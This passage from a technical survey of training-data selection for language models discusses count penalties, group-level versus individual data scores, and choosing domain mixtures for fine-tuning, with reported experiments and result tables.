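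The count penalty helped much more when the selection was too narrow without it. Fan and Jaggi also tried a fixed score, the similarity between a document's embedding and the target's. Selecting by this score used only 17% of the pool, and the model overfitted. Adding the penalty raised the share to 50% and lowered the target loss from 3.426 to 3.362 and the web loss from 3.394 to 3.158. The penalty was less necessary with the learned score because that score changes as the model learns, so it can stop favoring documents that no longer help.

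How quickly it moves away depends on how long it retains old gradient scores. With a long memory, the learned score also kept choosing the same documents, and the model overfitted after about 20 billion training tokens. With almost no memory, it used most of the pool but estimated relevance to the target tasks less accurately. An intermediate setting gave the lowest target loss and is the version in the first row of the table.

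### Groups with equal average scores

The experiments so far compare whole selection methods, which usually differ in more than how they treat groups. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) isolate the group effect by building groups of computer-generated texts that have nearly equal average individual scores but differ in variety, with texts from 1 to 20 topic clusters. They measured each group's effect by training on it, and compared three ways of choosing groups for a longer training run. The table shows average benchmark scores, in per cent.

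| Model and group size | Random | Average individual score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5,120 texts | 30.9 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| Pretraining, 10,240 texts | 30.8 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning, 128 texts | 34.2 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning, 512 texts | 34.0 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

Group scores did best every time, but by small margins. In the first row, 94% of their lead over individual scores comes from one of the eight benchmarks, a reading test called SQuAD, where group scores reached 16.2% and individual scores 10.3%. With the larger groups, the two methods tied on SQuAD. Individual scores could also barely distinguish the groups, because the groups were built to have equal averages. The experiment therefore shows that group effects can matter in such cases, but not how common these cases are in ordinary data.

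In the theory behind the experiment, Jiao and Xiong prove that the gap between a group's effect and its members' average effect is at most proportional to the diversity of the members' gradients, so the gap is zero for identical copies. This seems at first to contradict the removal examples, where copies produced the largest errors.

The difference is that they average the individual effects instead of adding them. Suppose the model takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, either on one example or on the average gradient of the group. To second order, the average individual change in the target loss exceeds the group's change by

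$$\frac{\eta^2}{2|G|}\sum_{z\in G}(g_z-\bar g)^\top H_f\,(g_z-\bar g)$$

Here $g_z$ is an example's gradient, $\bar g$ is the group's average gradient, and $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the target loss. A second copy changes neither the average effect nor the group's step, so it creates no gap. In a diverse group, the members' separate errors partly cancel in the average step. If the loss curves upwards in the directions of those errors, the group lowers the loss more than its members do on average. In the experiments, gradient diversity had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the measured gap.

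Jiao and Xiong also tested existing selection methods on pools of paraphrased web pages, with 1, 10 or 50 paraphrases of each page. With 1 or 10, methods that consider relations between examples did better on text-generation tasks, but all methods did about equally well on multiple-choice questions. With 50, one of these methods overtook random selection only after Jiao and Xiong tripled the weight it gives to relations between examples. A method that accounts for redundancy can therefore still fail to beat random selection if that weight is too low for the amount of redundancy in the data.

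Training on every group to measure its effect takes a lot of compute. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets and trained a text encoder to predict which subsets help with which queries. A group's score is a weighted average of its members' similarities to the query, with more weight on strong similarities, whether positive or negative. Two copies of a text therefore score the same as one. But replacing one copy with an equally relevant text on a different point doesn't change the score either, so the formula doesn't favor groups that cover both points.

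### Choosing the mixture of domains

Variety can also mean balance between broad kinds of data, as with the class quotas for CIFAR-10. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, chose 1,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-8B from a pool of 50,000 in eight domains such as mathematics, code and dialogue. Their method uses trial runs to predict how many examples to take from each domain, then takes the highest-scoring examples within each. The table shows how much the loss on held-out tasks fell with each method; a larger fall is better. The first three methods use the same computationally intensive scores for individual examples.

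| Selection | Fall in held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.694 |
| Equal number from each domain | 0.666 |
| Highest scores overall | 0.603 |
| Dissimilar examples (k-DPP) | 0.581 |
| Coverage of the pool (facility location) | 0.554 |
| Random | 0.549 |
| All 50,000 examples | 0.548 |

Equal quotas account for about two thirds of the learned mixture's lead over taking the highest scores. The two general diversity methods did much worse, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because they didn't use the compute-intensive scores. Facility location, the coverage function that Schoenegger and Roth used for explanations, was barely better than random choice here.

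The learned mixture favours dialogue, creative writing and question answering, whereas selecting by the highest individual scores favours mathematics and general language tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the combined benefit of examples from different domains often exceeded the sum of their separate effects, while examples within a domain tended to be redundant. A submodular score can represent the redundancy but not the extra benefit of combining domains. In about 100 groups of three examples, adding pairwise interactions to the individual effects reduced the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.004.

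Switching to a score that takes little compute, based on the size of the model's errors, lowered performance more than three times as much as replacing the learned mixture with equal quotas (to 0.597, compared with 0.666). The results therefore don't show that the mixture matters more than the choice of examples, despite the paper's title. For selections of 500 examples or fewer, equal quotas did as well as the learned mixture or slightly better.
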